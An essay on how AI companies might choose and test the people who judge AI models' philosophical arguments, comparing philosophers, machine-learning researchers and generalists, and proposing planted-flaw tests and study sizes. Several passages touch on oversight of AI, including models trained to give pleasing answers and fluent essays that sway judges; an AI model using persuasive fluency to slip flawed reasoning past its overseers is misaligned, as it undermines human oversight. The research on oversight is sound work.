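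Some cases are much safer, such as the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which Cooper and colleagues' raters all rejected. A test made of such cases could rule out careless reasoners. But the perfect Kantian and the perfect utilitarian would both pass, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

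## Philosophers, machine-learning researchers and generalists compared

A company can hire philosophers, machine-learning researchers or generalists (able people trained in neither field) to judge AI philosophy. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which all three groups judge the same philosophical arguments. Existing studies test one group alone or compare philosophers with the public, and many ask participants to do something other than judge arguments, such as give a verdict on a trolley case.

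The nearest comparison comes from forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts, mostly on threats to humanity, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of predicting events. They spent several months exchanging arguments about what might cause human extinction. Although the two groups had read many of the same arguments, the median AI expert ended up giving a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The choice of judges can therefore matter a great deal, but nobody knows yet which group judged better.

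The following table is therefore an informed guess about the four abilities an overseer needs.

| Ability | Philosophers | Machine-learning researchers | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising progress | Strong, because they know what others have tried | Weak on old arguments, good on formal results | Weak, because old arguments look new |
| Recognising confused questions | Practised, but may dismiss a rival school's questions | Quick to ask what would settle a question, but may swap it for an easier one | May ask the naive question that experts no longer ask, or miss the confusion entirely |
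| Estimating difficulty | Know the history, but may exempt their own theory | Used to problems that yield to effort | Have little to go on |
| Resisting persuasion | Good at checking steps, weaker when they like the conclusion | Know how training rewards pleasing answers | Have no theory to defend, but are exposed to fluent writing |

### An old argument in new words

Suppose an AI's essay argues that evolution undermines belief in objective moral facts. Evolution favoured whatever moral attitudes helped our ancestors to survive and have children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes also matched the facts. A generalist might find this original, but a specialist would recognise it as an argument that the philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006. She would also know David Enoch's reply that survival is generally good, so attitudes that promote it will often be correct,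 and she would know the standard objection that this reply assumes a moral claim. She could then focus on judging whether the essay adds anything to that exchange.

The same specialist may have spent twenty years defending one side of the question. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) criticises people who shape Claude's values for denying that morality is objective. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured objective moral facts, so a team whose members all denied them would be unrepresentative even of philosophers. But everyone who grades essays on this question has some view of it, including people who have never heard of the debate. A philosopher can at least name her view, so a company can pair her with someone who rejects it.

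### Does the profession underrate its own questions?

Dai has accused philosophers in general of underestimating how hard philosophy is. In a discussion on LessWrong, he complained that they show little interest in metaphilosophy or in whether AI will be good at philosophy. He also thought they propose solutions to old questions with high confidence, seldom attack their own ideas and seldom argue that people should remain uncertain. He partly exempted ethics from the last complaint.

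The philosopher Simon Goldstein disagreed. He said that most academic philosophers take the difficulty seriously, that metaphilosophy is flourishing, and that the confident tone of papers is largely a convention. Dai asked for examples, and Goldstein and another academic philosopher answered.

| Dai's question | Goldstein | The second philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| Do philosophers move into metaphilosophy because their problems prove too hard? | Knew of no specific case, but thought people often turn to metaethics out of frustration with ethics | Few switch entirely, but many become more interested in methods with experience |
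| Do they want future AI to be good at philosophy? | Knew of no one, except for the end of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Many would like a better research assistant |
| Have any called for a pause in AI development to allow time for philosophy? | Many he knew in AI safety would love a pause, but he wasn't sure any had called for one, since it wouldn't happen | Basically agreed with Goldstein |
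| Do they admit that their own solutions have failed? | Few of his friends had, though he left one research area partly because he grew pessimistic about it | Often, though rarely in print |

The second philosopher's examples were Hilary Putnam, who was famous for changing his mind on basic questions, and Wesley Salmon, who gave up his influential account of causal explanation after Philip Kitcher produced counterexamples. Another participant mentioned Chalmers, who once gave three theories of consciousness 10%, 30% and 30% of his confidence and left the last 30% for something else.

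These examples show that some eminent philosophers are suitably modest, but not how common such modesty is. Goldstein also concedes a good deal to Dai, particularly on AI. But some of Dai's signs are poor measures of whether someone respects a problem, since a philosopher can think the problem of consciousness is extremely hard and still see no point in a petition.

The reason philosophers sound confident matters for hiring. Dai suggests that journals reward novel solutions but not confusion. If so, moving a philosopher to an AI company that rewards admitting doubt would remove much of the problem. He also suggests that people who find philosophy hopelessly hard leave the profession. If so, a company that hires only professors will miss some of the people who best understand how hard philosophy is, and should also consider those who left.

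A commenter's less flattering explanation was that philosophers often argue to show which group they belong to. Someone replied that this might be true in political philosophy, but that taking a side on the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't seem to show membership in any group.

### Where the conclusion came from

Suppose a model writes a thoughtful essay concluding that its developers may retrain it whenever they like. A philosopher would check the argument, but a machine-learning researcher would also want to know whether the model had learned it from its developers, which most philosophers wouldn't think to ask.

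*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. If a model trained on such a document repeats one of its arguments, the model's agreement is hardly independent support for that argument. A researcher could train a copy without the document and see whether it still reached the same conclusion, or have the model write a hundred essays in reply to differently worded questions.

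Such experiments can show where a conclusion came from and how stable it is, but not whether it is true. A researcher who likes measurement may forget the difference. For example, if a team scored models on how consistently they answer moral questions, a model that gave the same wrong answers every time would get full marks.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion described a similar temptation in AI alignment research. Researchers start with a large, obscure topic, such as how an AI should reason under uncertainty, then pick a small part they can formalise or test and hope to work outwards from it. The participant accepted that most science advances this way but thought it was probably too slow to make advanced AI safe. Dai, who has worked on such problems, thought they were simply very hard and saw no evidence that a more philosophical approach would have been faster.

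Formalising a question is sometimes the breakthrough. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to know what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alan Turing answered by defining an imaginary machine, and people accepted his definition partly because very different definitions by other mathematicians covered exactly the same calculations. A commenter who works on AI theory told Dai that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science can now make many of their problems tractable. Turing's success makes this view reasonable for some questions, but it gives less reason to expect similar success with fairness, because people who propose different definitions of fairness tend to keep disagreeing.

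Researchers can also underrate how hard philosophy is, and Dai thinks many alignment researchers do. Another commenter told him that ethics is ultimately a matter of preference and that the rest is game theory and science, but admitted they hadn't thought hard about philosophy for years.

### Able outsiders

Generalists have no published theory to protect and won't embarrass former students by changing their minds. They are also plentiful, so a company can collect many independent judgements of one essay and average out individual errors. They may also ask what a term means when specialists stopped questioning it long ago.

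Generalists' main weakness is that they have to rely more on how an essay reads. Lay people did badly at picking out Dennett's answers and saw no advantage in philosophers' moral reasoning, but a company could select much more capable people. How well a carefully chosen generalist would do is unknown.

A generalist with no philosophical theory can still have philosophical opinions. They may assume that morality varies between cultures, or that only consequences matter, without knowing that the view has a name and well-known objections. A philosopher who shares the opinion has at least encountered the objections. People with nothing at stake may also not bother to read a difficult essay a third time.

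### What training adds

Philosophers do well on reasoning tests, but this could be because good reasoners choose philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez reviewed the earlier research in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024) and found no strong evidence either way. They had found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

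Prinzing and Vazquez then obtained much better data. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025) analysed records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students completed surveys at the start and end of their degrees, so the researchers could compare final scores while adjusting for starting scores.

Philosophy majors were a self-selected group. Each additional standard deviation in score on the verbal section of the SAT, a college admissions test, raised the odds of majoring in philosophy by 57%. Students who described themselves as curious and intellectually rigorous were also more likely to choose it. Scores on the maths section made no significant difference.

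After the adjustment, philosophy majors still did better than other students on four of the five measures:

| Measure at the end of the degree | Philosophy majors | Other students | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school | 573 | 540 | 0.48 |
| LSAT, a largely logical test for law school | 157 | 155 | 0.35 |
| Self-reported habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour | | | 0.24 |
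| Self-reported openness to other views | | | 0.21 |
| Quantitative section of the GRE | | | No significant difference |

Philosophy ranked first among majors with enough students on the first three measures. The differences are still modest when choosing between individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, a philosophy major would beat another student with the same SAT scores about 63% of the time on the GRE verbal section and 60% on the LSAT.

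The adjustment may have missed some of the philosophers' head start. The 57% figure implies that they began about 0.45 standard deviations ahead on the verbal SAT (the natural logarithm of 1.57). If a tenth of the variation in SAT scores is noise, adjusting for them would miss about a tenth of that lead, which might account for 5 of the 33 points on the GRE. So noise isn't a serious problem. Abilities that the SAT doesn't measure are a bigger one, and Prinzing and Vazquez point out that it has no section devoted to logical reasoning. Students who were already good at logic may have chosen philosophy and then done well on the LSAT.

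Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) also checked whether only the best philosophy students had taken the later tests, and found no sign of this. In *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, they disclose that the American Philosophical Association, which would welcome a favourable result, paid for the research.

None of the five measures requires anyone to judge a philosophical argument. Prinzing and Vazquez mention a study that comes closer, in which Farieta and Delprato matched trainee teachers in Colombia who had studied philosophy with similar trainees who hadn't. Those who had studied it did better on a test of reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

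People may not need a whole degree to learn this. In argument mapping, students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion in one box and the reasons and objections in others, and fill in the premises the author left out. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which students mapped passages from philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. They improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than control students on the LSAT's logical reasoning questions. Graders who didn't know who had taken the seminar also rated their final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. A 2007 review by Claudia Álvarez found gains of about 0.8 standard deviations from courses with a lot of argument mapping and about 0.3 from ordinary philosophy courses.

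The Princeton figure is twice the LSAT difference for a philosophy degree, but the two aren't really comparable, because Cullen's students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, worked closely with their teachers and took the test soon afterwards. Still, a company could probably teach generalists in a few months to find missing premises. Mapping arguments should also make them less likely to be swayed by fluent writing, because a diagram leaves out most of the prose, but it won't teach them to recognize an argument that was already made in 2006.

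Research on other subjects also suggests that people get better at what they practise. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that two years of graduate school in psychology greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while two years of chemistry didn't. A machine-learning researcher has presumably had much more practice at noticing flawed experiments than flawed premises about fairness.

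### Who does the work now

In July, Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that AI companies have begun to hire more philosophers. Dai had earlier compared AI companies to a firm that builds a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell, at Anthropic.

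Philosophers led the writing of Claude's constitution, but the team also included machine-learning researchers and generalists. The two lead authors, both philosophers, are Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on personality alignment (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, *Scaling Laws*), and Carlsmith, who confirmed his part in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. The other named authors are Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, who previously ran a charitable foundation. The list also credits several Claude models.

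Dai's comparison overlooked Google DeepMind, where the political philosopher Iason Gabriel has worked since 2017. Gabriel was teaching at Oxford and working in international development when a friend suggested he apply (Baird, 2026, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*). For a time he was the only philosopher at a leading AI company, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. In a 2020 paper he argued that getting a machine to follow a set of values is hard, but that choosing the values is harder because people disagree deeply.

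In May 2026 Henry Shevlin of Cambridge joined DeepMind in a new role titled "Philosopher", as Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported. Shevlin (2026) lists his subjects in the role as machine minds, human-AI relationships and human flourishing.

OpenAI spreads the work much more widely. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to its specification of how models should behave. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments comment on it. Philosophy isn't among the departments named, though some contributors may well have studied it. The contributors' philosophical judgement now matters more because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised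 the guidance around five broad values so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Writing such a document is a different job from grading a model's philosophical essays, and a company could employ excellent philosophers to write it but nobody to grade the essays. LMCA's raters, who have done the most careful published grading, are conceptual researchers in AI safety and don't clearly belong to any of the three groups, so their close agreement is weak evidence about how ordinary philosophers or machine-learning researchers would do.

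Dai's comparison with physicists also somewhat overstates what philosophers can offer. Physicists bring a fusion company theories that have passed many experimental tests, but as Dai notes, there is no settled ethics for an alignment researcher to learn. A philosopher can identify the known problems with each answer, which is useful but not enough to determine which answer to build into an AI.

### One of each

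Since the three groups have different weaknesses, a company might put one person from each on a team. Whether this helps depends on how the team reaches its decisions.

Suppose that unsound arguments come in three equally common types. Some have a known refutation, which a philosopher spots 80% of the time and anyone else 20%. Others are products of a model's training, which a machine-learning researcher spots 80% of the time and anyone else 20%. The rest contain an ordinary gap in reasoning, which everyone spots half the time. If the judges work independently, the teams reject these shares of unsound arguments:

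| Rule | Three philosophers | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if anyone objects | 79% | 87% |
| Reject if at least two object | 50% | 36% |

The mixed team does better when any one judge can reject an argument, but worse when rejection takes a majority, because the one judge who can see a specialised flaw is usually outvoted. However, letting any one judge reject an argument also means rejecting more sound ones. If three judges each wrongly object to 10% of sound arguments, independently of one another, the team rejects 27% of sound arguments when one objection is enough and 3% when it takes a majority.

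A sensible compromise is for each judge to write down objections alone and then explain them to the others, who decide whether each objection succeeds. A flaw is much easier to see once somebody points it out, as with Gettier's cases. OpenAI reports a similar experience from writing its specification. People often reached real consensus after describing the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

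The compromise fails if the others defer. A generalist may assume that the philosopher is right about ethics, and a philosopher may accept a claim about training because it comes with a graph. Writing objections down first gives some protection, because everyone can see who changed their mind and ask why.

Some participants in Dai's discussions preferred to combine the skills in one person. One thought it easier to teach philosophy to quick, able alignment researchers than to persuade established philosophers to change what they work on, and also suggested recruiting graduates. Combining the skills avoids the problem of the lost vote, but a person trained in both subjects by the same small community may share that community's blind spots.

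Dai wants philosophers to make obscure AI safety problems clear to decision-makers, which is a different task from judging. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem with it. Solving the problems they can see may therefore lead to an earlier release, with the obscure ones still unsolved. On this view, making an obscure problem clear is almost as good as solving it. Dai says this explained why he had felt bad on hearing that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. A commenter replied that someone inside the company could make such problems clear to its employees, and Dai hoped that Carlsmith would.

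Another commenter doubted that leaders stop even for obvious problems. The US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI about a week after the company's model Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If the commenter is right, explaining a problem well won't be enough to delay a release. A good explanation would still help on a mixed team, where a philosopher who notices a flaw in an argument has to get a machine-learning researcher to see it before the team accepts the argument.

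## How to test a person's ability to judge AI philosophy

There is no published comparison, so a company choosing overseers would have to test them itself. A test needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key needs the ability that the test measures. If poor judges write the key, people who share their mistakes will get the best marks.

In 2024, AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. In the announcement, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt suggested a "science of philosophy" that would test models on new questions "with ground truth held back". But the announcement also defines philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them, so it isn't obvious what the testers would hold back.

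Testers can partly work around the lack of an answer key. They can plant a flaw in an argument, use questions that philosophers have since settled, or rely on a panel's judgement. They can also check whether a judge's verdicts change when they shouldn't, which requires no key.

### Flaws that the tester creates

A tester can plant an error in an otherwise sound argument. For example, the tester could start with the argument that every right gives way in some emergency, so no right is absolute, and change the conclusion to "so there is some emergency in which every right gives way". This doesn't follow, because different rights may give way in different emergencies, and a reader can see that without having any view about rights. The person being tested should identify the bad step and explain what is wrong with it.

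Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models caught the first set of errors too easily for the test to be useful, so Litvak had to delete text as well as alter it, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

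The philosophical counterpart is a missing premise, which is probably the most useful flaw to plant. But philosophers often leave out obvious premises, so the tester has to remove one that a reader couldn't reasonably fill in.

Someone who objects to every step will find every planted error, so the tester also has to count false alarms. Litvak didn't count them, which makes the results hard to interpret. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had their own flaws.

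*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both the errors an AI checker misses and its false alarms. The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five machine-learning papers that at least one of them had co-written, and counted how many the checker found. They also examined by hand 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 other papers, to see how many were real. A philosopher could do the same with her own papers, where she knows which steps matter and which ones she was never happy with.

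Grading the errors by difficulty is harder. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) classifies replacing "effect" with "affect" as a subtle error, and a false statement about how researchers combined their data as a clear one. But how hard a philosophical error is to spot doesn't depend on how small it is on the page, so the tester would do better to try the items on a few dozen people first and see which ones they miss.

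A person can also do well on planted errors and badly on real ones, which Litvak considers the benchmark's most important limitation. Philosophers who make real errors usually believe what they are writing, and the mistake may not have a name. Planted errors are ones that somebody already knew how to describe, so they favour people who have studied lists of fallacies.

The broken argument and the intact one form a matched pair that differs in one step. If a judge is asked which is better, the correct answer is the intact one, and the judge can't use topic, length or style to find it because they are the same in both. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument that Cooper and colleagues rated are nearly a matched pair, since they open in almost the same words but criticize different premises.

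It is better to show each judge only one version of an argument, chosen at random, because seeing both reveals where the flaw is, and an overseer normally gets only one essay. If a group accepts 80% of the intact arguments and 75% of the broken ones, it has barely detected the flaws, however sensible its comments sound.

Testers can also mix confused questions with real ones. The person being tested should reject only the confused questions and name the false assumption in each. Results will depend partly on what people already know about the subject, as with the time at the North Pole, but a tester can avoid this by inventing a subject and giving everyone the same page of rules. For example, the rules might describe a football league whose two divisions never play each other and whose teams are ranked only within their division. "Who came third in the north?" has an answer, but "Who came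 third overall?" falsely assumes that there is an overall ranking.

Including some questions that rest on false assumptions measures whether people check what a question assumes. It can't establish that they would catch a false assumption in a theory of the mind, where experts would disagree about the correct answer. If half the questions are confused, people will become suspicious of every question, so the tester should keep the share low and not reveal it.

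### Debates that have since been settled

Old philosophical debates can supply test questions whose answers were found only after the debate began. A tester could give judges Ayer's 1946 rule for telling meaningful sentences from nonsense, without naming him, and ask whether it excludes anything. Church's proof, published three years later, provides the answer. Michael Clark's 1963 repair to the definition of knowledge would also work, because Saunders and Champawat soon found counterexamples to it.

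This design comes closest to testing whether someone can recognise progress before everyone else does. It works only if the judges don't know the outcome of the debate. Specialists may remember it, so the tester needs obscure debates and should ask afterwards whether anyone recognised them. Even then, some judges will know the answer without remembering where they learned it.

A debate can also be called settled because philosophers lost interest or followed someone influential, as many seem to have followed Quine. The safest debates to use in a test are those that ended with a proof or counterexample that the losing side accepted. Few debates end this way, so those that do may not be typical of philosophy.

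Software might help find more. Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and recorded which positions each author defended or attacked, with the supporting passage. It found 6,059 distinct positions. The resulting map separates, for example, papers for and against John Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A similar map of journals from the 1950s could point to objections that authors stopped answering, though a person would still have to find out why they stopped.

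A tester who can wait a few weeks can ask for forecasts instead. Judges read a new essay with ten objections to it and give the probability that each objection will survive a day's discussion among specialists. Forecasts are usually scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the objection survives and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. This scoring rewards people for knowing how confident to be, which a count of right answers doesn't measure.

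A forecaster may do well just by knowing the specialists, since predicting that someone who always wins arguments will win again takes no philosophical skill. To address this, the tester could run the discussion with two separate panels and use only the objections on which both reach the same verdict. A small trial could use the ratings that Cooper and colleagues already have of 52 critiques from before and after a long discussion.

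### Borrowing a panel's judgement

Most published tests of judgement treat an expert panel's ratings as the correct answers, so they measure how closely a person's ratings match the panel's.

Testers can make a panel's answer key more trustworthy by dropping doubtful items. In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised agreement among researchers by 15 percentage points. But this filtering also removes items on which good judges disagree. A test of the remaining clear cases can weed out poor judges but probably won't separate good judges from excellent ones.

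The panel also has to include people from different intellectual communities, not only different philosophical schools. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher Bradford Saad, one of the judges, says he had already met many of the interesting ideas in a prize-winning essay in the writings of "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong. He suspected that he would otherwise have greatly overestimated the essay's originality, as many of his academic colleagues might. A panel made up only of those colleagues could have agreed on a wrong answer key and had no sign of the mistake.

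The competition's judges also agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order. LMCA's raters had similar trouble ranking decent critiques.

Psychologists have a method that does without a key. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, work out both the right answers and each person's competence from the pattern of agreement. In the simplest version, a person knows the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *D* and otherwise guesses. Two people, *i* and *j*, then give the same answer with probability

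(1 + *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ) / 2.

Three judges are enough to solve for every *D*. Here is an invented example:

| Judges | Share of answers that match | Product of their *D*s (twice the share, minus 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ann and Cho | 66% | 0.32 |
| Bill and Cho | 62% | 0.24 |

Ann's *D* is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8. She knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Bill and 70% for Cho. The method then gives better judges more weight when working out the answer key. When Bill and Cho both disagree with Ann, they narrowly outvote her, by odds of about 9.3 to 9.

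The method assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody, that the questions are equally hard, and that people's errors are independent. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) mention eyewitnesses who answer the same questions about a robbery, which suits the method because they all saw the robbery. Philosophers who learned ethics from the same teacher suit it less well because they may share errors, as witnesses might if they compared notes before answering.

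The arithmetic also can't show whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong, because a key with every answer reversed fits the pattern of agreement just as well. Batchelder and Romney suggest choosing the version in which most people do better than chance. That is reasonable when an anthropologist asks villagers about their own customs. But whether most judges of AI philosophy do better than chance is part of what the tester wants to find out, since fluent prose might fool most of them.

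*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) reports that the method also assigns people different levels of competence by luck, sometimes very different ones, even when they are all equally good. The paper offers a statistical check for this, which a company would need to run before calling anyone a better judge.

### Verdicts that shouldn't change

A tester who doesn't know whether an argument is good can still use it to test a judge. The tester gives the judge the argument twice, some weeks apart, changing the order of the examples or the style of the prose the second time. The less the judge's grade changes, the better the judge scores.

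A judge who gives every essay six out of ten will pass this test, so it works only alongside a test with right and wrong answers. Rewriting an essay can also repair or damage its argument, so someone who didn't do the rewriting should compare the two versions before anyone takes the test.

People also tend to forgive bad arguments for conclusions they like. To measure this, a tester asks people for their opinions well in advance, then gives them equally bad arguments for both sides. For example, one argument might be "nobody has shown that fish don't suffer, so they do", and the other "nobody has shown that fish suffer, so they don't". The correct response is to reject both. The score is how much more often a person accepts bad arguments for conclusions they like than for conclusions they don't.

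PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes experiments in which agreement with the conclusion affected ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Whether people stated their own beliefs before or after rating made no apparent difference. Among university students, psychologists have found almost no link between intelligence and this sort of bias, so hiring clever people isn't a remedy.

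The tester has to ask whether *this argument* supports the conclusion. If asked instead how likely the conclusion is, a person with other good reasons to believe it will sensibly give a high figure even after reading a bad argument.

### Whether a score means anything

A reliable test gives the same person about the same score twice, but it is valid only if it measures the ability the tester wants to measure. A spelling test can be very reliable and still be worthless for choosing people to oversee AI philosophy.

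Even experts are somewhat inconsistent with themselves. For *EngTrace* (2025), 15 engineering experts labelled the steps in models' solutions as correct or incorrect, and later relabelled some of the solutions without seeing their first labels. They agreed with their own earlier labels (a kappa of 0.83) only slightly more than they agreed with each other about steps (0.78), though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. They agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.97) on final answers, which are much easier to check.

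The easiest way to make a test more reliable is to make it longer. If people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a test with four questions has a reliability of about 0.17, one with 20 questions has 0.5, and one with 60 has 0.75.

The noise that puts a ceiling on LMCA scores also limits how well any test can appear to predict anything. If *R* stands for reliability, then

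observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R* of the test × *R* of the outcome).

Suppose a company checks its 60-question test against supervisors' ratings of overseers, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be about 0.61 even if the test measured exactly the right skill. If the true correlation were 0.5, the company would see about 0.31 and might discard a useful test because its supervisors' ratings are inconsistent.

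Validity is harder to establish, and no formula can guarantee it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out conditions under which scores on machine-learning benchmarks can support wider scientific conclusions. For a test of overseers, the wider conclusion is that people who find planted errors in two-page arguments will also catch an AI's own errors in long ones. Somebody has to check this directly by tracking how well both high and low scorers do as overseers.

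A good test would also let a company find out whether it can train people to judge AI philosophy. The evidence from journals isn't very encouraging. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, found that training helped referees detect only about half an error more on average. Cochrane has low certainty in this result, which comes from one trial of 418 referees.

### What happened when a fellowship tried it

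The MATS fellowship places about 120 people at a time with AI safety mentors. For its summer 2026 round, many mentors had applicants take a "research taste" exercise, which asked them to assess a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Research taste is closely related to philosophical judgement, and MATS could compare applicants' scores with mentors' decisions.

The comparison is part of a large analysis by MATS (2026). It lists no author, but someone at MATS presumably wrote it, since it uses MATS's own application records and recommends changes for the next round.

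MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants, of whom mentors ranked about a quarter as people they might take. A randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher on the work test than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A composite score for research experience, technical skill and soft skills did about as well, at 62%. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the work test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier.

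The exercise and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the exercise seems to measure something that a CV doesn't. But MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that adding the exercise's first part to the composite improved prediction by only about 5 points, a gain that chance could nearly explain. Both were weak predictors, and combining two unrelated predictors of that strength should produce a gain of roughly 5 points, so the small gain isn't a sign that the exercise failed.

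One better reason for doubt is that the mentors probably saw the scores, since according to the analysis they looked past the high scores of applicants who had misused AI. If a mentor used the score to decide whom to rank, the score was bound to predict the ranking.

Ranking well also isn't the same as doing good research. Over three rounds, scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted fairly well who got into MATS, but had practically no correlation with how mentors rated their later work. Those ratings are themselves a blunt measure, since each mentor's marks for different qualities mostly rose and fell together. The summer 2026 fellows had just started when MATS wrote the analysis, so nobody yet knew whether research taste would predict performance better than coding.

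Each mentor could choose whether to use the exercise, and the applicants who took it had stronger records than those who didn't. MATS thinks this made the exercise look better than it was. But it may have made the exercise look worse, because it is harder to predict who will succeed once the weakest applicants are gone. The composite, for example, picked out the ranked applicant 82% of the time across everyone who applied for this kind of research, but 68% of the time among those who got past the earlier stages.

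MATS flagged 24 of the applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. A company that lets prospective overseers take the test at home, unsupervised, may end up measuring their AI tools instead of their own judgment. I would run the test under supervision, and then perhaps run a second version that allows AI help, since overseers will have it at work.

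### Proposals from the essay competition

The AI Impacts competition drew 90 entries. Several proposed ways to test philosophical skill, though in AI systems and not in people.

Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for an essay arguing that researchers should build more datasets to test skills such as detecting errors, noticing when small errors add up, and identifying misleading statements. The datasets would cover enough subjects to show whether these skills are general. He and his colleagues later built FindTheFlaws along these lines. Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge who also rated arguments for LMCA, liked that the idea was practical but noted that its success would depend on exactly what went into the data, which the essay mostly left open.

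Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed benchmarks for "cross-context deduction", which means drawing a conclusion from premises that come from different places. The philosopher David Manley, one of the competition's judges, objected that they used "context" to mean roughly a field of inquiry when discussing people, but the text a model is given when discussing language models, so a fact about one doesn't carry over to the other. An overseer has to catch this kind of ambiguity. AI Impacts published Manley's comments alongside the winning entries.

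Popper and von Stengel's idea might be more useful for testing people than for testing models. A tester could give a judge twenty AI essays to grade over two days, with a premise in the third essay that contradicts one in the sixteenth. Each essay would look fine alone. None of the other designs would catch an overseer who reads each essay carefully but doesn't notice that the AI contradicts itself across them.

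Saad also called for datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning in AI systems, and for simple demonstrations of philosophical mistakes that could become catastrophic in more powerful systems. People could take most of these tests too, so it would make sense to test a model's overseer as well as the model.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose that philosophers judge 70% of arguments correctly and generalists 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (this is called power) and at most a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two accuracies, the number of judgements each group needs is

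*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a gap between 70% and 60%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 judgements. To detect a gap between 70% and 65%, each group needs nearly 1,400.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, with one from each person, but recruiting 350 philosophers to judge one argument each is impractical. If one person judges many arguments, the results partly reflect that person's accuracy rather than the accuracy of philosophers in general. With *m* judgements per person, the total number of judgements has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. If people's true accuracy varies by about 10 points, as before, *ρ* is about 0.048.

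| Judgements per person | Judgements needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 20 | 670 | 34 |
| 60 | 1,340 | 23 |
| 200 | 3,700 | 19 |

Increasing the number of judgements from 60 to 200 reduces the number of people needed by only four. With fewer than about 17 people per group, no number of judgements is enough, because the researchers can't tell whether they have found a difference between professions or happened to recruit a few good philosophers.

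### A study that would settle some of this

Three groups make three pairs to compare, so researchers need a stricter standard to avoid finding a difference by chance. That raises the requirement to about 30 people per group, each making 60 judgements. Recruiting 40 people per group would leave room for dropouts and bad items.

| Part | Material for each person | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
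| Main test | 60 short AI essays, half of them with a broken step | Accepting intact essays, rejecting broken ones and naming the flaw |
| Questions | 20, of which a few are confused | Rejecting only the confused ones |
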